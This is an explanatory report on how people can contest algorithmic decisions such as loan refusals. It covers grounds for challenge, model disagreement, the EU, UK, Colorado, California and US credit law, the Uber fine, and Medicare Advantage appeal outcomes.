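Explanations can be stronger evidence of discrimination, a topic Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Huang and Grote argue that a statement such as "you would have got an interview if you had been white" may be enough by itself to demand that an employer revoke a decision. Other cases need more evidence, such as that of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and failed to get low-skilled service jobs after employers used personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have led to an interview would help Behm, but Behm would also have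 to show that the illness explained the result and did not affect the work. Reports from earlier jobs were useful for this.

An employer can also choose which explanation to give, because many counterfactuals are true at once. "You would have got an interview with a PhD" may be accurate but useless to someone who suspects discrimination. Checking every possibility takes a lot of work, because a model might favour white men without favouring white people or men in general. Ten protected characteristics give 1,023 combinations to check, even if each has only one alternative.

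### Wrong data

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversing a decision, and wrong data is the most straightforward. The applicant has to prove what the correct data are and show that they would change the decision. The size of the correction matters:

- If removing the false debt lowers the woman's score from 12% to 11%, the refusal stands.
- If it lowers the score to 9%, her application goes to a loan officer.
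- If it lowers the score to 6%, she gets the loan.

This ground assumes that the model is right about people whose data match her corrected data. A lender that denied this would be questioning the model it uses for its other applicants.

People have to find an error before they can contest it, and explanations are a poor way to do so. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a mistake in her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her what ratio she needed, since she could calculate that hers was already low enough. But the bank might give her a counterfactual explanation about something else, such as her savings. Showing her the data on file and asking whether they are correct would be simpler and more reliable.

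### Evidence the model did not use

A decision can be correct given the data on file and still be wrong given other evidence. Huang and Grote describe a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, a vegan, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual pattern does not apply.

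In the loan example, suppose the debt really is the woman's and her risk of default, based on the recorded data, is 12%. She can also document six years of rent paid on time, which the model does not use. Suppose a quarter of applicants with the same recorded data have such a history, and 3% of them default, compared with 15% of the rest. The average is 0.25 × 3% + 0.75 × 15% = 12%, so the model's prediction is correct for the group as a whole. But the woman has shown that she belongs to the quarter with a 3% risk, and on all the evidence she should get the loan.

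Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground with a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, the proof holds only if the lender's limit is a 50% risk of default. With a limit of 10%, more evidence can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose the lender approves 100 applicants, each with a 7% risk, and seven default. New evidence then shows that 50 of them have a 2% risk and 50 have a 12% risk. The lender approves the first 50, of whom one defaults, and refuses the other 50, of whom 44 would have repaid, so the number of wrong decisions rises from seven to 45.

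The lender still benefits. A 10% limit makes sense if a default costs the lender nine times as much as turning away a good customer. Its costs then fall from 63 units (7 × 9) to 53 (9 + 44). The proof holds if mistakes are measured by their cost to the lender instead of their number. This matters less for contesting, because a lender that considers new evidence only from people it has refused will not turn anyone else away.

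In practice, the lender has no model that includes rent payments, so nobody knows the 3% figure. The applicant has to argue that her evidence lowers the risk enough, and the lender has to judge it case by case. Freiesleben and colleagues think lenders should be most willing to do this when the model is inaccurate or very uncertain about the person.

### Disagreement among equally good models

The third kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, where models of similar accuracy give different predictions for the same person. It results from the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. If a lender could have used a similarly accurate model that gave a different prediction, an applicant may ask why the lender's model should decide the case.

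Suppose the lender trains 100 equally good models, and 60 of them would refuse the woman because they put her above the 10% limit, while the other 40 would not. Only one decision is correct on her data, so either the 60 models or the 40 are wrong, and a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this in general and use the smaller share, here 40%, to measure how open the decision is to challenge.

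However, the 40% describes the procedure for choosing a model, and the woman is contesting one particular decision, so it does not mean there is at least a 40% chance that the lender was wrong to refuse her. If her true risk is above 10%, all 60 models that refuse her are right, and so is the lender. Agreement among the models can also mislead, since all 100 might wrongly refuse her if her file contained a false debt.

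The amount of disagreement between models varies. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether people will return to prison. They built 78 alternative models and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time, although the models weighted the same factors quite differently. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the threshold.

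Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, found more disagreement in American data on reoffending. For 48% of the people, at least one of 500 models disagreed with the others. A complete search of more than two million simple decision trees raised the figure only to 52%, so a deployer may not need a huge number of models to find most of the disagreement.

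To check whether its models conflict, a deployer needs to vary the training data, not only the models' settings. In a simulation where half of the cases were impossible to predict, training 200 models on different random samples of the data revealed most of the conflict. Training 10,000 models on identical data and varying only their settings revealed much less. A lender that varies only the settings could therefore wrongly conclude that its models agree.

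The result also depends on which models count as equally good. In a test on employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included any model within 10 percentage points of the best model's 78% accuracy. A lender could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not a serious alternative. Singh and Castillo set a much stricter limit of about one percentage point.

### Should disagreement overturn a decision?

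Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to reverse a decision. Disagreement among models is better grounds for a review than for a reversal, because it shows that the data do not settle the case but does not show which answer is right.

An applicant can contest a refusal by proving that her file is wrong, even if the lender has already accepted a certain rate of error. Suppose the lender refuses people with a 12% risk of default. It knows that 88 of every 100 would repay, but the other 12 would cost it too much. That is a good reason to refuse an applicant who says only that she would have repaid. But if her corrected file puts her risk at 6%, the lender's reason for refusing people at 12% does not apply to her.

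The reply also partly answers a challenge based on disagreement between models. The lender chose its model knowing that any model makes errors, and the fact that other models exist does not show that it chose badly. It could also average its 100 models to get one answer for each applicant. But the average would not make the woman's case any clearer, and a lender that hides the disagreement loses a useful warning.

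That warning can add to the lender's existing safeguards. The lender already sends applicants who score between 8% and 10% to an officer, which covers many of the cases where models disagree because the risk is close to the limit. But the woman scored 12%, which is outside that band. If the other models put her anywhere from 3% to 30%, the lender has learned little about people like her, and an officer should look for more evidence.

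Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly recommend human oversight when many models disagree about a person. The number of reviews depends on how much disagreement the deployer requires before a case is reviewed. If a lender's models disagreed as often as those in Catalonia, reviewing every case with any disagreement would mean about 600 reviews for 2,000 applications. It is also unclear how much it matters that models disagree when a person makes the final decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that earlier research generally did not test this.

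Singh and Castillo go further and would resolve disagreement among the models in the person's favour, by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces. They describe this policy as a built-in appeal. The table compares the policy with a typical single model of the same kind and with the tool now in use.

| | People who did not return to prison but were classed as high risk | People who returned to prison but were classed as low risk |
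|---|---|---|
| Single model | 43% | 17% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 28% | 31% |
| RisCanvi | 5% | 84% |

The policy avoids falsely labeling many people but misses more of those who do return to prison. The average of sensitivity and specificity rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%, so the effect was much like raising the threshold for a single model.

Singh and Castillo defend the policy for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person and the law traditionally gives them the benefit of the doubt. The case is weaker for loans, since a borrower who cannot repay suffers as well. The outcome would also depend on how many models the lender trained, because each extra model can lower an applicant's lowest score but never raise it.

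### Asking the model

The woman can prove that a debt is not hers, but she cannot tell whether it changed the decision unless somebody runs the model again without it. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore let people test a limited number of alternative inputs. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, works out such a right in detail:

1. After an unfavourable decision, the person has 30 days to ask for access to a test version of the model.
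2. They can submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case, and see the score and percentile for each.
3. The deployer must use the version of the model that made the decision. If it has not kept that version, the presumption favours the person.
4. A large enough change gives the person grounds for appeal, and the deployer has to justify it. Examples are a change that reverses the decision or moves the person by more than 15 percentile points.

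In Stewart's invented example, Maria, who is 58, applies for an engineering job and scores 0.42, below the required 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to explain why the year should matter, though Maria does not win automatically.

Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal cases, in which people who had access to evidence about the system usually won. This is weak support because one person classified all the cases, the totals differ between tables, and people with strong claims may be more likely to get access.

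A query is a counterfactual even when the person chooses it, so Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about explanations applies here too. The result best supports a challenge when the person has corrected a wrong input, as with the woman's debt, or changed one the deployer is not allowed to use. Finding that a smaller loan would have been approved does not show that the lender was wrong to refuse the larger one.

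People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest giving them case workers who know the model and the field, as a doctor knows which questions to ask about a headache. This would help people without expertise but make the right more expensive to provide.

### Gaming and secrecy

One objection is that people will use queries to learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries are far too few to reconstruct a complicated model, and that testers have sent matched applicants to American landlords since 1968 without causing widespread gaming.

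This reply is less convincing for a simple credit model. An applicant can find the lowest income that would get her approved, to within $1,000 on a scale from zero to $128,000, in seven queries by halving the range each time. With fifty queries, she could do this for seven of the lender's ten inputs, one at a time. She can learn which figure to exaggerate without understanding the whole model. The lender would be better protected by checking payslips and other documents, which it should do anyway.

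People could also pool their queries. To prevent this, Stewart suggests watching for coordinated patterns and limiting each person to ten queries a month across all applications. But that limit would leave people with too few queries, since Stewart estimates that the standard tests for discrimination alone take 10 to 15 and each person has only 30 days. For fraud detection, where gaming is a greater danger, Stewart would allow access only through licensed representatives.

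Deployers can also cheat by programming the test version of a model to hide a bias that remains in the real one, much as some carmakers rigged emissions tests. Stewart proposes unannounced inspections and records that show whether the two versions treat cases alike.

The other main objection concerns secrecy. Stewart would disclose only the model's outputs and keep its code and training data private, but Huang and Grote warn that enough outputs could let an outsider copy the model or infer sensitive information about people in the training data. Known protections require limiting the number of queries, which also makes it harder for an honest applicant to find an error. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that access could expose business secrets, but argue that a right to contest means little without it. They question whether a deployer should automate decisions at all if it cannot give people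 enough information to contest them.

### Contesting the system

All the grounds so far take the lender's aims and its 10% limit as given. Suppose the woman's debt is her own, her true risk is 12% and she has no further evidence. The refusal was then correct by the lender's standard. She might still object that the limit is too strict, that the model should not use her zip code, or that a machine should not refuse anyone without a person looking at the file.

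Alfrink and colleagues take this wider view. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) reports that they want AI systems to be open to human intervention "throughout their lifecycle", with a procedure that connects the people affected to those in control. People could then dispute a system while developers are still designing it, and deployers would use these disputes to improve it. Their framework sets out five features of such systems and six practices for developing them, but when the paper appeared, nobody had validated the framework and it gave practitioners little guidance on applying it.

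The wider view has been less common outside research. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found that most treated contesting as an appeal after a decision. The responses also showed a need to settle the more basic question of what people should be able to contest.

Huang and Grote prefer a narrower definition because objecting to a system requires different evidence from objecting to a decision and puts the burden of proof on different people. A person contesting a decision has to find an error in her own case, whereas the developer and deployer should have to show that the system is reliable and fair for everyone. The woman can correct her own credit report, but to argue that the limit is too strict, she would need to know how many people just above it would have repaid. Even the lender does not know that unless it has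 approved some of them at random.

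## What legal rights do people have to contest a decision?

In the EU and the UK, people can generally contest a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement. From January 1, 2027, people in Colorado can ask for human review even if an employee made the final decision. But the deployer has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the new law does not let people sue a deployer that refuses. Several other laws entitle people to information, such as a notice or an explanation, but not to a new decision. Under American credit law, the woman cannot make the car lender reconsider, but she can dispute the false debt with the credit bureau and sue the bureau if it does not investigate properly.

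### Decisions made by a machine alone

The main European right is in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for this right. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's introductory notes give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

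If the car lender operated in the EU, its refusal of the woman at 12% would meet all three conditions, since no officer looked at her file. If she had instead scored 9% and an officer had refused her, Article 22 would apply only if the officer's part in the decision was not meaningful. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a token review is not enough, so an officer who follows every score does not count as meaningful involvement. But the applicant can't see how the officer reached the decision, and the lender has an incentive to exaggerate the officer's role.

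The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban, which binds the lender whether or not anybody objects. If it were only a right that people had to invoke, a lender that automatically refused 600 people, 20 of whom objected, would have to deal with only those 20.

The ban has three exceptions. A deployer can fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but the authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly, and a lender whose officers already read some of the files would find it harder to show that full automation is necessary. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

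A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The woman could insist that an officer open her file, send in proof that the debt is not hers, and ask the lender to reverse the refusal. If a law authorises the decision, as it might for a benefits agency, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not explicitly require them to include these three rights.

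The GDPR gives the lender a month to respond to her request, or three if it is complex. It does not specify what evidence the officer must read, or under what circumstances the officer must change the decision. Under Article 16, she can also make the lender correct inaccurate data about her, whether a person or a model made the decision, but the lender does not have to decide again after correcting it.

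### Scores from another company

Article 22 seemed to have a gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In one case, SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a lender a negative score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. But the lender could not have explained the score, because SCHUFA kept the details of its method secret.

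The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore covers credit bureaus as well as lenders. An applicant may be able to use it against the bureau even if a loan officer signed the refusal, as long as a poor score nearly always leads to refusal. The Kenyan bank that gave the bureau's score a weight of 85% would probably meet that test if it operated in the EU.

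A second ruling, in February 2025 (case C-203/22), concerned what people can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The court ruled that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. Telling the person how different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a formula is not. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

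The court reasoned that people need an explanation to contest a decision. But Freiesleben and colleagues' argument suggests that such explanations often give people weak grounds for contesting it unless the data are wrong.

### The Uber fine

On August 21, 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

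The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings of a case covering incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of fraud, such as needless detours or accepting trips without intending to complete them, or when customers' ratings were too low. It permanently deactivated accounts if ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them, but that it had since stopped both violations.

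Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Sterling that its policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. CNIL, the Dutch authority's French counterpart, worked with it on the case, and CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". If Uber is right about permanent deactivation, the most serious finding fails, but a court might still have to decide whether losing a few days' income to a temporary suspension is a significant effect.

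The two sides also seem to disagree about when a human has to be involved. Uber points to the chance to dispute a suspension afterwards. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. Article 22 makes a right to contest a condition for using the contract and consent exceptions, but that right does not make an automated decision lawful if no exception applies.

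Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years, and the authority has not published a total. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The maximum is 4%, or about €1.78 billion.

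The case has been slow for the drivers. A French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained on behalf of 171 of them in 2020. The complaint had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in 2024 for sending data outside the EU. Fines do not compensate anyone, so the Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the drivers get their data, is preparing a class action. Uber has appealed against the 2026 fine, and the European Data Protection Board noted in October that there was no final court decision.

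### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The new text would have set out when automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting by banning them. It would also have let a deployer use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, which would have removed the car lender's main difficulty.

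The EU had not adopted any change to Article 22 by mid-November 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that governments had dropped the proposal from an early compromise draft (*The Digital Omnibus*), and welcomed this in March (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). On November 17, the German news site Netzpolitik still described the GDPR changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

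### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that deployers base on the output of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

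Article 86 covers decisions in which a person was also involved, so the applicant who scored 9% could ask for an explanation even if an officer had considered her file carefully. But she could not use Article 86 to make the lender review the refusal. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and after the ruling in C-203/22, the GDPR already entitles people refused by a machine alone to a similar explanation. Article 86 is therefore most useful when both a person and a model contributed to the decision.

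It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 of the EU AI Act yet. The article has formally applied since August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules that define a high-risk system.

### The UK's reversal of the default

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but on February 5, 2026 it replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The main change is that a British deployer can now generally fully automate a significant decision if it provides safeguards, without having to show that the decision falls under one of the three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

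Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It also requires the deployer to consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22B sets the limits on sensitive data. The safeguards in Article 22C require the deployer to tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets the government make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

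Once the decision has been made, a refused applicant has much the same rights in London as in Paris, but the lender has more freedom beforehand in London. A British lender that refuses people automatically does not have to prove that automation was necessary for the contract, and it can offer human review only to those who ask. Review therefore depends more on the applicant's willingness to complain. If only 20 of 600 refused applicants ask for a review, the other 580 decisions stay automated.

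### Colorado from January 2027

Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on May 14, 2026. The law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It replaces the requirements of a 2024 act, according to the General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The law covers decisions on education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It applies if a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law still applies if a human makes the decision, which can take a case outside Article 22. People have these rights after an "adverse outcome", which can be a refusal or an offer on much worse terms than similar people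 get, such as an interest rate high enough to put the loan out of reach.

Suppose the woman lives in Colorado and the lender refuses her on January 10, 2027. The law works as follows:

1. Before using the model, the lender must give a clear notice that it does so. A prominent link or posting close to the application form is enough.
2. By February 9, 30 days after the refusal, it must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language, and explain her rights. It must also give her a simple way to ask for more, including the model's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
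3. If she asks, the lender must tell her how to obtain her data and correct anything that is factually wrong.
4. She can also ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, which the lender must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The right to correction covers facts, not opinions, predictions or scores. The woman can use it to remove the debt, but not to demand that the lender change 12% to 6%. To get a new decision, she has to use the fourth step or apply again.

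The lender can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells her it is doing so. It must also keep records for three years. These may include the model's version number, which would help identify the version used in a disputed decision, but the law does not clearly require the lender to keep a working copy of that version.

### What counts as meaningful human review

Colorado defines the reviewer's job in much more detail than the GDPR does. The deployer must choose somebody with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. That person must:

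- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its main limitations, the kinds of input it uses and the principal factors behind it.

An officer who only checks that the model ran correctly would fail this test. The officer would have to look at the evidence, such as the account manager's letter confirming that the debt belongs to somebody else. It is harder to prove that an officer has simply deferred to the model. An officer who upholds 95 out of 100 refusals may be deferring, or the model may have been right in those 95 cases.

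The law does not define "commercially reasonable". If the car lender refuses 600 people a year, one in five asks for a review and each review takes an hour, the lender needs 120 hours of an officer's time. LendingClub rejected 337,277 applications in 2012. With the same share of requests and time per review, it would have needed about 67,000 hours, or the work of more than 35 full-time staff. A large online lender could argue that this is unreasonable for small loans, while an applicant could reply that a lender able to process so many applications can afford to check the disputed ones. The law does not specify whether to weigh the cost of reviews against the size of the loan, the lender's profits or the harm to the applicant.

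The attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. The law requires the attorney general to consult consumer advocates, deployers, developers and regulators, accept written comments and hold at least one public hearing. A broad "commercially reasonable" limit would benefit businesses by letting them refuse expensive reviews, but it could make the right to human review useless to consumers in the industries that automate the most decisions.

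### Gaps and enforcement in Colorado

The law has wide exemptions. Its main rules don't cover medical devices that the FDA oversees, or most hospitals and other health-care providers except when they make employment decisions. Insurers subject to Colorado's own rules on predictive models count as complying. The definition of a consequential decision excludes fraud-prevention technologies, so a benefits claimant whom a fraud model flags may have no rights under the law. The employment provisions cover only jobs that create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, which would exclude a driver who works as an independent contractor.

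Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which creates no new private right to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. People can still sue under existing laws, such as Colorado's ban on discrimination, and a court would divide the fault between developer and deployer. But the woman was harmed by a wrong record, not by discrimination. If the lender ignored her request for a review, she could complain to the attorney general and hope for action.

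There may be little hope of that. For the first year, the legislature gave the department of law $46,190 for this work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. An office with so few staff can pursue conspicuous violations, but it cannot examine many individual complaints.

### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy regulator completed its rules in 2025, and according to Rijo, the duties on automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027. These duties cover significant decisions about finance, housing, education, health care and work, including work as an independent contractor. They apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so the rules are closer to Article 22 than to Colorado's law. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other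 relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

A business must tell people about the technology before using it and, on request, explain how it reached a decision about them. It must also let them opt out, unless it chooses to offer an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. None of the other laws described here requires businesses to offer an opt-out. A lender with few disputes might prefer appeals because it would have to review only the decisions people contest. If it allowed people to opt out, it would need another way to decide their applications before it had refused anyone.

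The rules would do little for the woman, though. They rest on the California Consumer Privacy Act, which exempts personal information that federal financial-privacy law already covers, including most of what a person puts in a loan application. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules, and individuals cannot sue over a breach.

### The older credit laws

Two federal laws from the 1970s apply whether a person or a model refused the loan. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The CFPB's commentary on those reasons allows the short list of factors that the woman received.

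The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies because the lender used a credit report. The lender must name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used, and tell her that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors. If she disputes the debt, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify.

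This deals with the cause of her refusal more directly than a right to an explanation would. It also protects her when she applies to other lenders, because they buy the same report. But the car lender does not have to reconsider after the bureau removes the debt, so she has to apply again. If her file is accurate and the model misjudged her for another reason, neither law gives her a right to appeal.

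Unlike Colorado's new law, both credit laws let individuals sue. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person can claim $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without proving loss, or actual damages for a negligent one. Most courts have not let people sue a lender for failing to send the notice the act requires, but people can sue a bureau over a poor investigation. Rebecca Sheppard had to go to court after her disputes failed.

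The lender can send a single notice to satisfy both federal and Colorado law, but the words "total debt" alone would not meet Colorado's requirements. The notice would also have to describe the model's role and tell the woman how to ask for a correction and a human review.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who is covered | What triggers the right | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People whose data fall under EU law | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Data protection authorities, and individuals in court |
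| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People subject to decisions based on most stand-alone high-risk systems | A significant decision that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | National authorities |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | People whose data fall under UK law | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | The data protection regulator, and individuals in court |
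| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Consumers, employees and job applicants, with wide exemptions | A refusal or much worse terms that a system materially influenced | The attorney general only |
| California's rules | Consumers and workers dealing with businesses under the state's privacy act | Use of technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | The privacy agency and the attorney general |
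| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit applicants | A refusal or other adverse decision on credit | Federal regulators, and individuals in court |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | People with a consumer report | An adverse decision based on the report, or a dispute about its accuracy | Regulators, and individuals in court for many violations |

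## Do appeals and human review correct wrong decisions?

Appeals correct many wrong decisions, but only for the few people who appeal. The best counts come from private Medicare insurance in the United States, where patients and their doctors appeal about one denial in nine and win about four appeals in five. Nobody knows how many of the denials that weren't appealed are wrong. Whether a human reviewer catches a mistake depends largely on whether the reviewer has evidence besides the system's output.

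### Who appeals, and who wins

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers provide the cover. These insurers require prior authorization for expensive services, which means they must approve the treatment before they will pay for it.

The health policy organisation KFF analysed the insurers' official returns in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In 2024, the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials (11.5%), and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 of those (80.7%). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

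Appeal rates and success rates differ widely between insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals. At CVS, 19.9% of denials were appealed, and at Centene, 95.5% of appeals succeeded.

A reversal does not always mean that the insurer misjudged the first request. As KFF points out, the doctor may have left out the documents that justified the treatment. In that case the denial was correct given the documents the insurer had, even though the patient needed the care.

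KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 2025 appeal success rates for the largest insurers of 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces. The drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be real, because the newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and weights each insurer by its membership instead of its number of appeals. Insurers also do not have to publish how many appeals they received, so a rate of 0% can mean that every appeal failed or that there were none.

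### How many denials were wrong?

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 100 of them and win 80. If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, 80 of those denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has looked again at the other 900. If they were all right, 8% of the denials were wrong (80/1,000). If they were all wrong, the figure is 98% (980/1,000). In general, if a is the share of denials appealed and w is the share of appeals won,

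lowest possible share wrong = a × w

highest possible share wrong = 1 − a × (1 − w)

This is the selective-labels problem again, because an insurer learns about its mistakes mainly from the people who appeal, and they are not a random sample. Some appeal because they have a strong case, which would make the 80% too high for people who don't appeal. Others appeal because they have a persistent doctor or a relative with time to help, while a very sick patient with a strong case may be too ill to appeal.

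The table applies the formulas to the official figures. The last three rows describe requests made in June 2024 for care after a hospital stay. Their figures come from two June 2026 reviews by the health department's inspector general, which KFF summarises in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
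|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

Appeals over nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as appeals of the other two kinds, but that does not prove that a larger share of the nursing facility denials were wrong. All three rows are consistent with the same share of wrong denials, for example 50%.

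The range narrows if we assume that the denials people appeal are at least as likely to be wrong as the rest. The overall share of wrong denials then can't exceed the success rate of appeals, so it lies between 9% and 81% for all services. There is some evidence that the extra appeals of recent years were not much weaker than the earlier ones. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and insurers still reversed more than 80% of those every year. If people had appealed the strongest cases first, the success rate should have fallen as more people appealed. But the rules on prior authorization also changed during those years, and nearly nine in ten denials still went unchallenged.

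The formulas also assume that appeals reach the right answer. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and if that reviewer disagrees, the plan's official quality rating suffers. KFF suggests that insurers may therefore grant some appeals to avoid that review, so some of the reversed denials may have been right. The upheld denials are also open to doubt, because a U.S. Senate investigation reported that Humana wrote templates for answering requests that enabled it to "uphold a denial on appeal".

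The insurer can estimate how many of its denials were wrong by checking a random sample of those that nobody appealed. Suppose independent doctors review 200 of the 900 unappealed denials and find that 60, or 30%, were wrong. Including the 80 overturned on appeal, the insurer can then estimate that 80 + 0.30 × 900 = 350 of its 1,000 denials were wrong, give or take about 60. Without the sample, it would know only that the number was between 80 and 980.

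### Denials linked to a predictive tool

None of these figures measures a predictive model's accuracy, though the record of naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles requests for several insurers, comes closest. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, naviHealth processed half of the nursing-facility requests in the review and denied 14% of them, while insurers denied 11% of the requests they processed themselves. When naviHealth's denials were appealed, insurers reversed 97% of them.

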